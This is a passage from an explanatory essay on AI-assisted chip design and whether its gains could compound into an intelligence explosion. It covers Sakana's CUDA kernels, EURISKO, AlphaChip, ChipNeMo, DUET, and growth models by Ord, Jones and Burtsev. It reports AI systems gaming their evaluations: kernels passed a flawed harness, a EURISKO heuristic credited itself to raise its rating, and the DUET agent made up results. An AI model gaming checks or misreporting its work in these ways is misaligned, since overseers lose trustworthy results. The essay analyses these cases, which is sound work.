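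Silicon is useful partly because it runs the design very fast. With a fast enough computer, engineers could use simulation to learn much of what they now learn during bring-up. This weakens the claim that they can only learn these things by building the chip, but it doesn't help a designer who has to finish one this year. Faster FPGA systems would reduce the need to learn these things from silicon, but they wouldn't help with errors in the wire model.

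### When the search finds a hole in the test

Testing on real hardware does not guarantee accurate feedback. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used library for AI programming. Sakana timed the kernels on real chips rather than predicting their speed with a simulator.

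Outside programmers reran the kernels and quickly found that some of the gains were false. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up. The fault was in the test harness, the program that timed each kernel and compared its output with a correct answer computed in PyTorch. By the programmers' account, a kernel could request memory for its output and receive an area that still held the correct answer. By skipping some or all of the calculation and returning what was already there, it could pass the check and run extremely fast.

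The system did not have to intend to cheat for this to happen. Suppose one kernel in 10,000 triggers the flaw by chance and appears 100 times faster than the original, while the best valid kernel is twice as fast. A search that tries 100 kernels has about a 1% chance of finding one that triggers the flaw. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 kernels and to over 99.99% with 100,000. Such a kernel will rank first, and an evolutionary search will use it as a starting point for more. This is the simplest form of the heavy-tailed error in the earlier selection example.

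Sakana acknowledged within days that its system had bypassed the correctness check and found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana then tightened the harness and revised its claims. Later in 2025, its researchers released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions, and added language models that look for incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. More varied tests should catch a kernel that works only by accident, but further search may find flaws in the new tests too.

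Simple arithmetic can also reveal some false results that measurements on real hardware miss. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the standard way takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. A chip that can perform at most 60 trillion such operations a second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds, so if a kernel's reported time is 0.1 milliseconds, either the time is wrong or the kernel uses a different method.

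Thompson's circuit and Sakana's kernels both came from searches that used whatever raised the score. Thompson's circuit could tell the tones apart, at least in its original position, but the false kernels were useless everywhere. Running the designs somewhere other than where the search had scored them exposed the weakness in both. Sakana could repair its harness and repeat the work in software. If an AI found a similar hole in the checks that a chip must pass before tapeout, the chip's makers might not discover it until the chips came back from the factory.

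### A ladder of checks

Chip designers can run a series of checks, and the later ones generally cost more and take longer. The delays below are typical but vary widely between projects.

| Check | Main cost | Delay | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | An engineer's time | Minutes | Impossible results, and designs that exceed a limit on area, power or memory speed | Anything the formula leaves out |
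| Simulator, with formal proofs | Software, engineers and up to thousands of processor-hours for a full run | Minutes to weeks | Wrong logic, and timing or power problems that known models predict | Errors in the specification or the factory's files, and faults that need very long runs |
| FPGA | Equipment, and the work of fitting the design onto it | Days to months | Faults in long runs and between hardware and software | Speed, power and size in the chip's own silicon |
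| Test chip | A share of a set of masks, or a full set | Months | Errors in transistor and wire models, and actual speed and power | Rare defects, ageing, and faults in parts of the design that were left off |
| Deployed fleet | Lost work, replacements and recalls | Months to years | Rare defects, ageing and unexpected uses | Wrong results that nobody notices |

Several teams can share a set of masks and split the wafer, so a test chip can cost each team less than a full set. FPGAs avoid the masks, but Foster reports that dividing a very large design among many of them is often a major engineering project in itself, and that FPGA use stops growing with design size above about 80 million gates.

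Engineers still need the earlier checks after running a later one. A small test chip can be used to measure speed, which an FPGA can't, but it may not contain enough of the design to run an operating system, so engineers may still need an FPGA for that test. A simulator can record every signal on every cycle, while on a finished chip engineers can observe only what reaches its pins or built-in monitors. When a chip fails in the laboratory, they therefore often try to reproduce the failure in simulation to find its cause.

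Some errors show up in deployed chips because so many chips are in use. In 2021, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally gave wrong answers without warning. If one machine in 3,000 has such a core, a test of 100 machines has about a 3% chance of including one, while a fleet of 30,000 would have about ten. Better simulation of the design can't identify the faulty cores, because the defects are in individual chips and not in the design they share.

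Finding an ordinary logic error after a chip is built is very expensive. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a few entries were missing from a table on the chip. Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost. A proof could have caught the error before manufacture, and the scandal encouraged Intel to invest in formal verification.

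A test chip for the smaller multiplier is worth its cost if the circuit's speed depends on wires more crowded than any the factory has measured. In that case, including those wires on the test chip matters more to the designer than including the multiplier.

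## Whether lessons carry over from one design to the next

A measurement of crowded wires helps the next project only if somebody stores it where the next designer will use it. That could be a neural network's weights, a library of finished designs, a set of written rules, the simulator or an engineer's memory. Researchers have tried all of these, and each can lose a lesson or keep it in a misleading form.

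### EURISKO's rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried written rules first. His program AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and a couple of hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, for finding interesting new concepts. It got as far as prime numbers, but its heuristics worked less well the further it moved from set theory, and it wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat therefore built a successor, EURISKO, that could discover new heuristics.

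EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one heuristic that recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a second heuristic by changing an "and" in that heuristic's conditions to an "or". The new version seemed relevant more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It then tracked how well each rule performed and eventually kept two.

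The best evidence that EURISKO's lessons carried over comes from a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships under about 200 pages of rules. EURISKO tested its fleets in simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design heuristics. For example, it learned to set most features of a ship near an extreme value, but not at it. After a month of overnight runs, its fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organisers of a later regional contest announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days beforehand. Although EURISKO's old designs no longer suited the game, its heuristics still applied, and it produced another winning fleet in two days.

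Lenat did not check how long EURISKO would have taken without the heuristics it had kept. He had also reviewed its work every morning, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game. One, which would be useless for designing real ships, exploited a rule that a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

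EURISKO's work on chips came closer to a controlled test. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes using the program to design devices for chips with several layers of transistors. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, had made some of the first such chips, and the field was so new that it had no experts whose rules EURISKO could copy.

EURISKO represented a device as a stack of cubic tiles. A metal tile above or below a channel tile acts as a switch that connects the tiles on either side of the channel. Tiles of n-type silicon connect when the metal is at a high voltage, and p-type tiles connect when it is at a low voltage. Without heuristics to guide it, EURISKO generated a small device every 0.9 seconds for thousands of hours and found very few good ones.

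Lenat and his colleagues then gave EURISKO about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its work in other fields. Each design now took about 30 seconds, but six of the first twelve were exceptionally valuable. All six came from a heuristic for making things more symmetrical. An ordinary switch has metal only above the channel, so EURISKO added a second piece below. The n-type version then connects when either piece is at high voltage, which is the logical operation OR. The p-type version connects when either is at low voltage, which is NAND. A later design put both pairs of tiles around a single channel and computed both operations at once. Gibbons made it in his laboratory in April 1982.

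It is hard to say how much the heuristics helped, because Lenat and colleagues put the unguided success rate below one in a billion in one passage and at one in 10,000 in another. The first figure can't have come from counting, since 5,000 hours of unguided search would have produced only about 20 million devices. With the second figure, finding a valuable device took about two and a half hours without the heuristics and five minutes with them, a 30-fold improvement even though each design took longer to generate. But people had written many of the general heuristics, so the experiment is better evidence that stored rules are useful than that EURISKO could learn them.

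### Why EURISKO stalled

Some of EURISKO's failures came from the way it judged and changed its own rules. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating because, Lenat found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. To prevent this kind of failure, he had to protect part of the program's code from being changed by its rules. In the chip work, EURISKO introduced a bug while modifying its own code, and afterwards treated the left edge of a device as if it joined the right edge upside down. It then reported a compact memory circuit that would have worked only if it were twisted into a Möbius strip.

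Lenat thought the deeper problem was how the program represented its knowledge. AM had modified short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Many mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. But heuristics took up to a page or more of code, and small changes usually ruined them. Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Useful new heuristics then began to appear. Even then, after about 500 hours on mathematics, EURISKO had found 11 valuable heuristics but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

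Lenat and Brown acknowledged in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than expected. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded from Lenat's work that the form of a discovery program's representations must closely match their meaning. If Haase is right, a chip-design AI that keeps its lessons as written rules also needs a good way to describe circuits, or its revisions will make those rules meaningless.

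Lenat later emphasised a different obstacle, lack of knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a system with little knowledge learns slowly. He estimated that EURISKO had about ten thousand pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old about a billion. His remedy was Cyc, a huge collection of hand-entered everyday knowledge. He expected it to be learning mostly on its own by about 1994, but its builders were still entering knowledge by hand long after that. Today's language models start with far more general knowledge than EURISKO had, so this obstacle is probably much smaller now, but it is still difficult to work out which rule led to a good chip.

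### AlphaChip and its training on earlier chips

AlphaChip keeps its lessons in a neural network's weights, which avoids having to write rules but makes the lessons hard to inspect. Ricursive's founders, Mirhoseini and Goldie, described the method with colleagues at Google in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip places a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. Their positions affect how far signals travel and how crowded the wires become.

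AlphaChip divides the area into a grid and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, the network takes in the circuit's connections, the positions chosen so far and the next macro, and gives every available grid cell a probability. With 100 macros and 900 cells, there could be as many as 900¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁵, arrangements, far too many to try. Once all the macros are in place, a conventional method arranges the small logic cells around them. The program then calculates

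reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density),

where λ and γ determine how heavily crowding counts. Wirelength is an estimate too. For each connection, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the points to be joined, and adds its width and height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Every move before the last earns a reward of zero, so the network needs many attempts to learn which early placements led to a good or bad result.

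The reward is a proxy score, so the network can't learn about the score's errors by training on it. But the *Nature* paper claims that the network can still learn general lessons about layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues first trained the network on blocks from Google's TPUs, then continued training it on a block it hadn't seen. They reported that pre-training produced better layouts in less time than starting from scratch, and that the benefit grew as they increased the number of training blocks from 2 to 5 to 20. With the network trained on 20 blocks, they reported producing layouts for five new blocks, each in under six hours, that were at least comparable to those of Google's engineers.

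That is direct evidence of lessons carrying over, but the system's own developers produced it using confidential designs. Blocks from the same family of chips may also resemble one another, in which case the lessons carried over only between similar designs. The time saved on a new block also doesn't include the time spent on pre-training. If pre-training took 1,000 hours of computing and saved 20 hours on each later block (invented figures), it would take 50 blocks to make up the time.

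### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent assessment of the method. Kahng later retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the *Nature* paper. The team tested Circuit Training, Google's open-source version of the method, on openly available processor designs and older academic benchmarks, and wrote their own versions of parts whose source code Google had not released. They compared its layouts with those produced by human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck.

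Simulated annealing usually achieved better proxy scores than Google's method, and the commercial tool and human experts often did better on the completed layouts. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues trained the network from scratch on each design, without pre-training it on other designs. Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, and had stated in its documentation that training from scratch gave comparable results on a public test design. This was therefore a reasonable test of the software Google had published, but it did not test whether lessons carry over.

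Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, circulated a critique in 2023 that later appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. He re-examined the published evidence without running new layout experiments. He argued that the *Nature* paper left out details needed to reproduce it, that its comparisons were too weak, and that the method had benefited from starting positions from a commercial tool. If he is right, some of the credit for AlphaChip's layouts belongs to other software. His critique is also a reason to doubt the paper's evidence on pre-training, but it doesn't show that pre-training has no effect.

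*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question. A year later, it published an addendum in which the Google team named the system AlphaChip, stressed the importance of pre-training and released a network they had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then defended their own work in a rebuttal, *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had left out pre-training, had stopped training too early and had used much less computing power, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512 and 8 graphics chips instead of 16. They also noted that Markov's employer sells competing software.

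Google's use of the system adds some evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of TPU, but has not described its progress in detail since. Google also said that AlphaChip had laid out more of the chip in each generation and that its layouts had improved. We would expect this if the system were learning from earlier chips, but its software and the chips themselves had also changed, so the trend alone doesn't show that such learning was responsible.

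In 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published an updated assessment that used a stronger version of simulated annealing and remained critical of Google's method. Much of the argument has been about whether AlphaChip is better than other methods, which is a different question from whether it learns from earlier chips. Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every design. If it produces better layouts than a pre-trained AlphaChip, pre-training AlphaChip isn't worthwhile for that task, but AlphaChip may still have learned a lot from earlier chips. Comparing AlphaChip's results with pre-trained weights and with random weights would show whether it had. Outsiders can do this on public designs with the pre-trained network Google released, but they can't repeat the pre-training because the 20 blocks used for it are confidential.

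### Company records and what they omit

A company that has designed many chips has code, documents, bug reports and emails from those projects. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia trains specialised models on its own register-transfer level (RTL) code, documentation and other engineering records, which companies that sell design software cannot see. Nvidia distinguishes this automation from autonomous chip design.

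Nvidia researchers described one such effort, ChipNeMo, in 2023. They further trained Meta's openly available Llama 2 models on more than 20 billion tokens, mostly from Nvidia's internal design documents and code. They tested the resulting models on answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design tools and summarising bug reports. These models generally did better than the originals, and the largest also outperformed GPT-4 on the first two tasks.

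This comparison comes close to isolating the value of stored records, because the underlying model was the same with and without them. The extra training also used very little computing power compared with Llama 2's original training. But the tests mainly show that a model can absorb what a company has written down and help engineers use it, not that it can learn from a multiplier that was too slow and design a better one.

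ChipNeMo could also look up relevant documents when answering a question. A document library is easier to correct than a network's weights, because engineers can delete an outdated document, but nobody knows exactly which weights to change. However, a search may return a design that looks relevant and isn't. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost within a minute of launch because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on the older rocket, but it was kept without a record of the conditions under which it was safe. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, and one number became too large for the space allotted to it.

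Much of what chip architects know is not written down. *Week 7*, a set of notes by Janapa Reddi and Tschand from a university course on AI and computer architecture, calls this tacit knowledge. A senior architect may explain a decision only by citing experience. The notes describe a talk in which Suvinay Subramanian, who works on TPU design at Google, said that architects make "subjective bets" and that Google tends to prefer simple hardware with more complex software. Two designs might perform equally well in simulation while only one suits the company that has to program and maintain it. A model given only the performance figures can't learn the reason for the choice, and the company may also lose it if the architect leaves.

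Failed designs are also missing from the data. Janapa Reddi and Tschand point out that architects learn from failed tapeouts that nobody publishes. Suppose a company has made 50 chips with crowded wiring, of which 30 failed, and 50 with looser wiring, of which 5 failed. If it archives only the successes, its records will contain 20 crowded designs and 45 looser ones, all of which worked. A model trained on these records could learn that crowded designs are less common, but not that 60% of them fail. It might even treat crowded wiring as an overlooked way to save space. This is a serious problem if, as Popper thought, we learn most from refuted guesses.

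Simulations could fill some of these gaps, because a failed design does little harm in a simulation. ArchGym, one of the systems the course covers, connects search programs to simulators of computer architecture so they can learn by trial and error. But Janapa Reddi and Tschand say that a detailed simulation of a realistic workload can take days or weeks, that few grants pay for large collections of results, and that producing a dataset helps an academic's career less than inventing an algorithm. They applied for funding to build such a collection and were turned down.

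Another system, Concorde, combines traditional formulas for processor performance with a neural network that learns the interactions those formulas miss. It is about 100,000 times faster than a detailed simulator, with comparable accuracy. Later projects can all use an improved simulator like this, even if their engineers know nothing about the designs that improved it. Like other simulators, though, it can carry old errors into new projects or go out of date.

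### Learning about a circuit by experiment

An AI can recover some unwritten knowledge by testing a circuit itself. RTL code is hard to understand from reading alone, because consecutive events may be far apart in the file. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI agent makes a guess about a circuit, tests the guess with design tools and revises it. In one example, the agent wrote an incomplete description of how a communication circuit makes another device wait. When it simulated the circuit, the expected pause did not happen, and the agent concluded that it had probably raised the clock signal too early. It then added the missing condition to its description.

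Smith and colleagues compared this approach with a similar AI workflow that could not run these extra experiments. Both used GPT-5 and the same summary of a single design, and each had one attempt at proving ten properties of that design. The workflow without the experiments still received reports from a formal proof tool and could revise its work, so the comparison tested the effect of additional feedback. That workflow proved three properties, and the version with experiments proved six, including the same three.

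One of the three extra proofs was for a property that the original workflow had proved only vacuously, meaning that the property held because the situation it described never arose. The most useful tool took a case where the proof software had found a property failing and recreated it in simulation. The agent used this tool 23 times across the ten properties, compared with 11 ordinary simulation experiments and two extra uses of the proof tool.

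This is encouraging but weak evidence. The workflows differed on three properties, and if each had been a coin toss, the version with experiments would have won all three one time in eight. That version also made many more tool calls, and Smith and colleagues did not give the original workflow the same extra computing for further attempts. They did this work at ChipStack, a company that built AI tools for chip verification and now belongs to Cadence. They also found that the agent sometimes made up results, or recreated a failure by forcing values onto wires inside the circuit instead of using the circuit's inputs.

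Duet's experiments taught the agent about the circuit it was working on. After a series of experiments, the agent writes a report on what it tried and concluded, and a company could save that report. But some findings, such as the exact delay a particular circuit needs, may be useless for the next design, while others, such as that a certain kind of test keeps missing a certain kind of bug, could be useful for years. Testing the agent on one circuit can't show whether it can tell which findings will apply to other designs.

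### A test with and without memory

If an AI designs a better adder after a multiplier project than it did before, its stored experience may be the reason, but its software may also have changed. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers could copy the system after it had completed several projects. They would leave one copy unchanged. In the other, they would restore the weights from before those projects, empty the library of past designs, remove any rules the system had written and undo any improvements it had made to its simulator. Both copies would then work on the same new design with the same tools, computing power and number of measurements. If the unchanged copy produced a better design, the stored experience helped.

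The computing budget must include the time spent searching the library and reading old reports. Otherwise, the copy with memory gets an advantage unrelated to the quality of its lessons. Researchers could also run a third copy with an equally large library of irrelevant projects to check whether extra text alone changes how the system behaves. They should separately report the computing used to acquire the experience, as with AlphaChip's pre-training.

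The new design must also be different enough from the old ones. A system that has already designed an 8-bit multiplier might do well on a slightly altered version by copying most of it. An adder for the same factory process would better test whether the system has learned general lessons about circuits, and an adder for an unfamiliar process would be a harder test. If the benefit disappears with the unfamiliar process, the system has probably learned about one factory's transistors and wires. Those lessons are still valuable, but they will need replacing when the factory adopts a new process.

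One pair of runs isn't enough, because AI systems often produce different designs from the same starting point. Suppose the final area has a standard deviation of 5% between runs, and the stored experience reduces the area by 2% on average. Researchers would need about 100 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is feasible with layout software but far too expensive with manufactured chips. Testing whether experience also makes the system better at learning would require a second round.

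Scoring designs only in software can penalize an AI for the lessons that are hardest to learn without building chips. Suppose one copy has learned from earlier chips that crowded wires are slower than the simulator predicts, so it leaves more space between them. If researchers score both copies with the original simulator, that copy will seem to have wasted area. They can run most of the comparison in software, but they need to make and measure at least a few of the designs to find out whether the extra space was necessary.

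## Whether the gains compound, and how fast

An AI that learns from what went wrong on its last chip should design a better one next time, but such steady improvement falls well short of the intelligence explosion Good described. The gains compound at an increasing rate only if each one speeds up the search for the next by more than the growing difficulty of chip research slows it down. Each gain also has to go through manufacturing and return to the designer before it can help.

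### The growth equation

Economists often describe feedback of this kind with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and r shows how strongly the present level affects that pace. When r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When r is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage. With r above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and under this equation A becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

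The equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes two years, the later ones take the times below.

| r | Years for each of the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | 150 | None |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | None |
| 1.2 | 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 | 11.6 | Year 15.5 |
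| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | Year 4 |

The last row is the earlier example of AI designers who run on the chips they design. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces it to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date when the equation reaches infinity only marks a time before which something missing from the equation must take over.

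The value of r depends on how research works. Many of these models build on one by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so if λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β is positive and measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, r equals 1 − β, and percentage growth slows. If the researchers are AIs and a fixed budget can run more of them as chips improve, then L rises in proportion to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Percentage growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β.

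The ratio λ/β is the number of times the technology doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In this model, growth accelerates if the ratio is above one, and the history of chips provides some evidence on whether it is.

### What past chip progress cost

In its 2025 analysis of the three loops, Forethought estimated that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research had produced about five doublings of computing speed per dollar. It gave the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself and about a 75% chance in combination with the software loop.

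Forethought also estimated that chips could improve about a millionfold before reaching physical limits, but only about a hundredfold without a change in the basic technology. Getting the rest would mean approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit. Forethought equated the full millionfold improvement with roughly two jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the past growth of computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take about 11 years and a millionfold one about 34.

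Forethought called these numbers very rough. Its probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. It also expected the return of five to shrink as chips approach their limits. The estimate covers all the research by chip designers, factories and makers of factory equipment, and an AI that designs better multipliers does only a small part of that work.

The best-known study of the subject seems to be evidence against compounding gains. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It concludes that research productivity is falling sharply, in chips and in nearly every other area it examines.

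Both findings can be true. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the roughly 42 years that the comparison covers. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives 5 doublings of density per doubling of effort, the same return that Forethought reports. The close match is partly luck, since density and computing speed per dollar are different measures.

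Each doubling of chip density needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. Bloom and colleagues' conclusion implies that a team of fixed size would have slowed down. The industry kept its pace by doubling its research effort about once a decade. If AI designers did all the work, and their number doubled whenever chip density did, each doubling would supply 100% more researchers, although the next would need only about 15% more.

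Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times as dense, and finds it unsurprising that adding another 32 million takes more people than adding the first one did. (It wrongly gives the increase in researchers as 25-fold.) The objection has some merit, because whether progress is slowing depends on whether one counts transistors or percentages. Ord makes a similar point about chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line but whose odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. He shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, because if one grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other.

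### How much of the effort was thinking

The return of five can't be credited to thinking alone, because chipmakers also bought better instruments, processed more test wafers and built more expensive factories as they hired more researchers. An AI that can reason about chips multiplies only the thinking, at least at first.

In a simple model, doubling every input doubles the research effort, but doubling only the thinking multiplies it by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. The return on thinking is 5 × s, which is above 1 only if s is more than 0.2. If s is 0.5, the return is 2.5 and the chip loop accelerates, but if s is 0.1, the return is 0.5 and the gains fade.

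Economists can estimate s from the share of a research budget that pays for thinking, provided companies divide their budgets sensibly. But that share reflects the present mix of inputs. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many designers and the same number of test wafers, the designers would run out of useful things to do, and s would fall. It would fall more slowly the better calculation can replace measurement, so the chip loop should be stronger if simulators can replace most tests.

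History is also a poor guide to the effects of a sudden increase in researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method of inferring from past growth rates whether a self-improving system would improve explosively, and warns that research may be hard to do in parallel. The industry took decades to multiply its researchers by 18, but a company with enough computing power could do the same with its AI designers in a week. Those AI designers would often duplicate one another's work or wait for the same result.

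In Jones's model, this problem delays the explosion without preventing it. With a return of five, β is a fifth of λ. Then if λ is 1, r is 1.8, and the singularity comes 4.7 years after the start of a first doubling that takes two years. If λ is 0.5, r is 1.4, and the singularity comes after 8.3 years.

### The length of one turn

The growth equation assumes that every small gain begins to help immediately. A chip improves nothing until somebody has made it, so Ord replaced the smooth curve with a staircase. In his model, Aₙ is the level of capability after n turns of the cycle, and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth turn. A singularity then requires two things:

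- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must be finite, so that infinitely many turns fit into a limited time.
- Aₙ must grow without limit.

The generation time can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition, that the total time be finite. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, as in the example of the AI chip designers, the total is finite, and adding the same small amount at every turn is enough to produce a singularity. If successive turns take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total has no limit, and there can be no singularity however large the improvement at each turn.

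Ord warns against relying on doubling time because it combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. A cycle that takes a month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If cycles stay the same length but their gains keep growing, doubling times can fall towards zero without producing a singularity.

Growth can be very fast even if its percentage rate eventually stops rising. Ord thinks the likeliest course for a strong feedback loop is that AI shortens the generation time, which is how long each turn of the loop takes, and growth speeds up until that time reaches a minimum. If each turn still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth then continues at a faster but steady percentage rate until it approaches some ceiling. He estimates that a turn can take anywhere from seconds, for a program that adjusts how an AI model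 uses its tools, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous.

Jalapeño gives an idea of the generation time for custom chips today. About 29 months separate the hiring of the first engineers from planned deployment at the end of 2026. Roughly seven passed before the first RTL code, nine between that code and tapeout, and 13 lie between tapeout and deployment. Suppose AI could do the nine months of design in no time at all:

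| What AI removes | Months per turn | Speed compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 1 |
| The time from first RTL to tapeout | 20 | 1.45 |
| All the time before tapeout | 13 | 2.2 |
| All the time before tapeout, and half the time after it | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Even an infinitely fast designer would shorten the cycle only from 29 months to 20, making it about 1.45 times as fast. Adding three months to train a new model on the finished chips, as Forethought's estimate suggests, reduces the speedup to 1.39. If every generation doubled a chip's work per watt, which is generous, annual growth would be 33% with a 29-month cycle and 52% with a 20-month cycle. That difference is large over a decade, but it comes from a one-time saving of nine months. Any further acceleration has to come from shortening the other 20 months or from larger gains per generation.

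Fast design could produce larger gains if it lets designers fit each chip to the AI models of its time, as Ricursive's founders hope. The 13 months after tapeout could also be shorter, because part of that time reflects decisions about testing, revision and data centres that another company might make differently.

### Products every year, lessons every three

Chip companies rarely finish one chip before starting the next, so new products can appear much more often than once every 29 months, which makes the cycle look faster than it is.

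Suppose a company starts a chip project every 12 months and each takes 29 months. It deploys new chips in months 29, 41, 53 and 65. But it starts the second and third projects in months 12 and 24, before it has deployed the first chip. The fourth project, which starts in month 36, is the first whose designers know from the outset how the original chip performed in use. The company deploys that fourth chip in month 65, three years after the first. If the company had instead waited until month 29 to start a new project, it could have deployed a chip designed with that knowledge in month 58.

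Engineers can apply some lessons sooner. They may have the first chip in their laboratory by about month 20, and the second doesn't go to the factory until month 28, so they can still correct a faulty circuit or a bad estimate of wire delay in the second design. OpenAI's late changes to Jalapeño show that a team can work this way. A finding that calls for a different architecture would probably come too late.

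AI designers get extra computing power from a new chip sooner than they get its lessons. Once the first chip is running in month 29, they can use it to work on whichever projects are in progress. A company with overlapping projects could therefore gain computing power every year while taking three years to learn fully from each chip. Measuring only how often the company releases chips would miss this slower learning.

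### Gain against delay

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences separates the strength of the feedback from its speed. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the strength is a "recursive reproduction number",

R = χa ÷ σ.

In the numerator, a is how much a small step in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, manufacture and everything else between an idea and its use. The denominator, σ, is how much harder research becomes with each step. The effects of small improvements grow from one turn to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

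Suppose a step in capability could make later chip research 30% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the next step is 10% harder. R, the surviving gain divided by the added difficulty, is then 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5. If designs have to wait for test wafers and only 30% of the gain survives, R falls to 0.9, even though the AI is as capable as before. These numbers are invented, but a real shortage of factory capacity could weaken the loop in the same way, as well as slow it.

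A delay limits how fast the gains can grow, but does not by itself change whether R is above 1. Burtsev shows that with a delay of τ, a small lead in capability can grow by at most a factor of R per turn, a growth rate of ln(R) ÷ τ, however much money and effort go into the research. With R at 1.5, the limit is about 18% a year for a 29-month cycle and 28% for a 20-month one.

At least in the simplest version of the model, more money or staff speeds up progress without raising R, because research advances faster but also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress therefore isn't evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement. A company that designs a chip in nine months with a large budget and an excellent team may have an R well below 1. Conversely, a loop whose R has only just passed 1 grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

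Burtsev also expects R to fall as a technology approaches its limits. If only a hundredfold improvement remains in today's kind of chip, σ will rise as engineers use up that improvement, and R can drop from above 1 to below it. A new kind of computing hardware could restart the process.

### Hardware and software together

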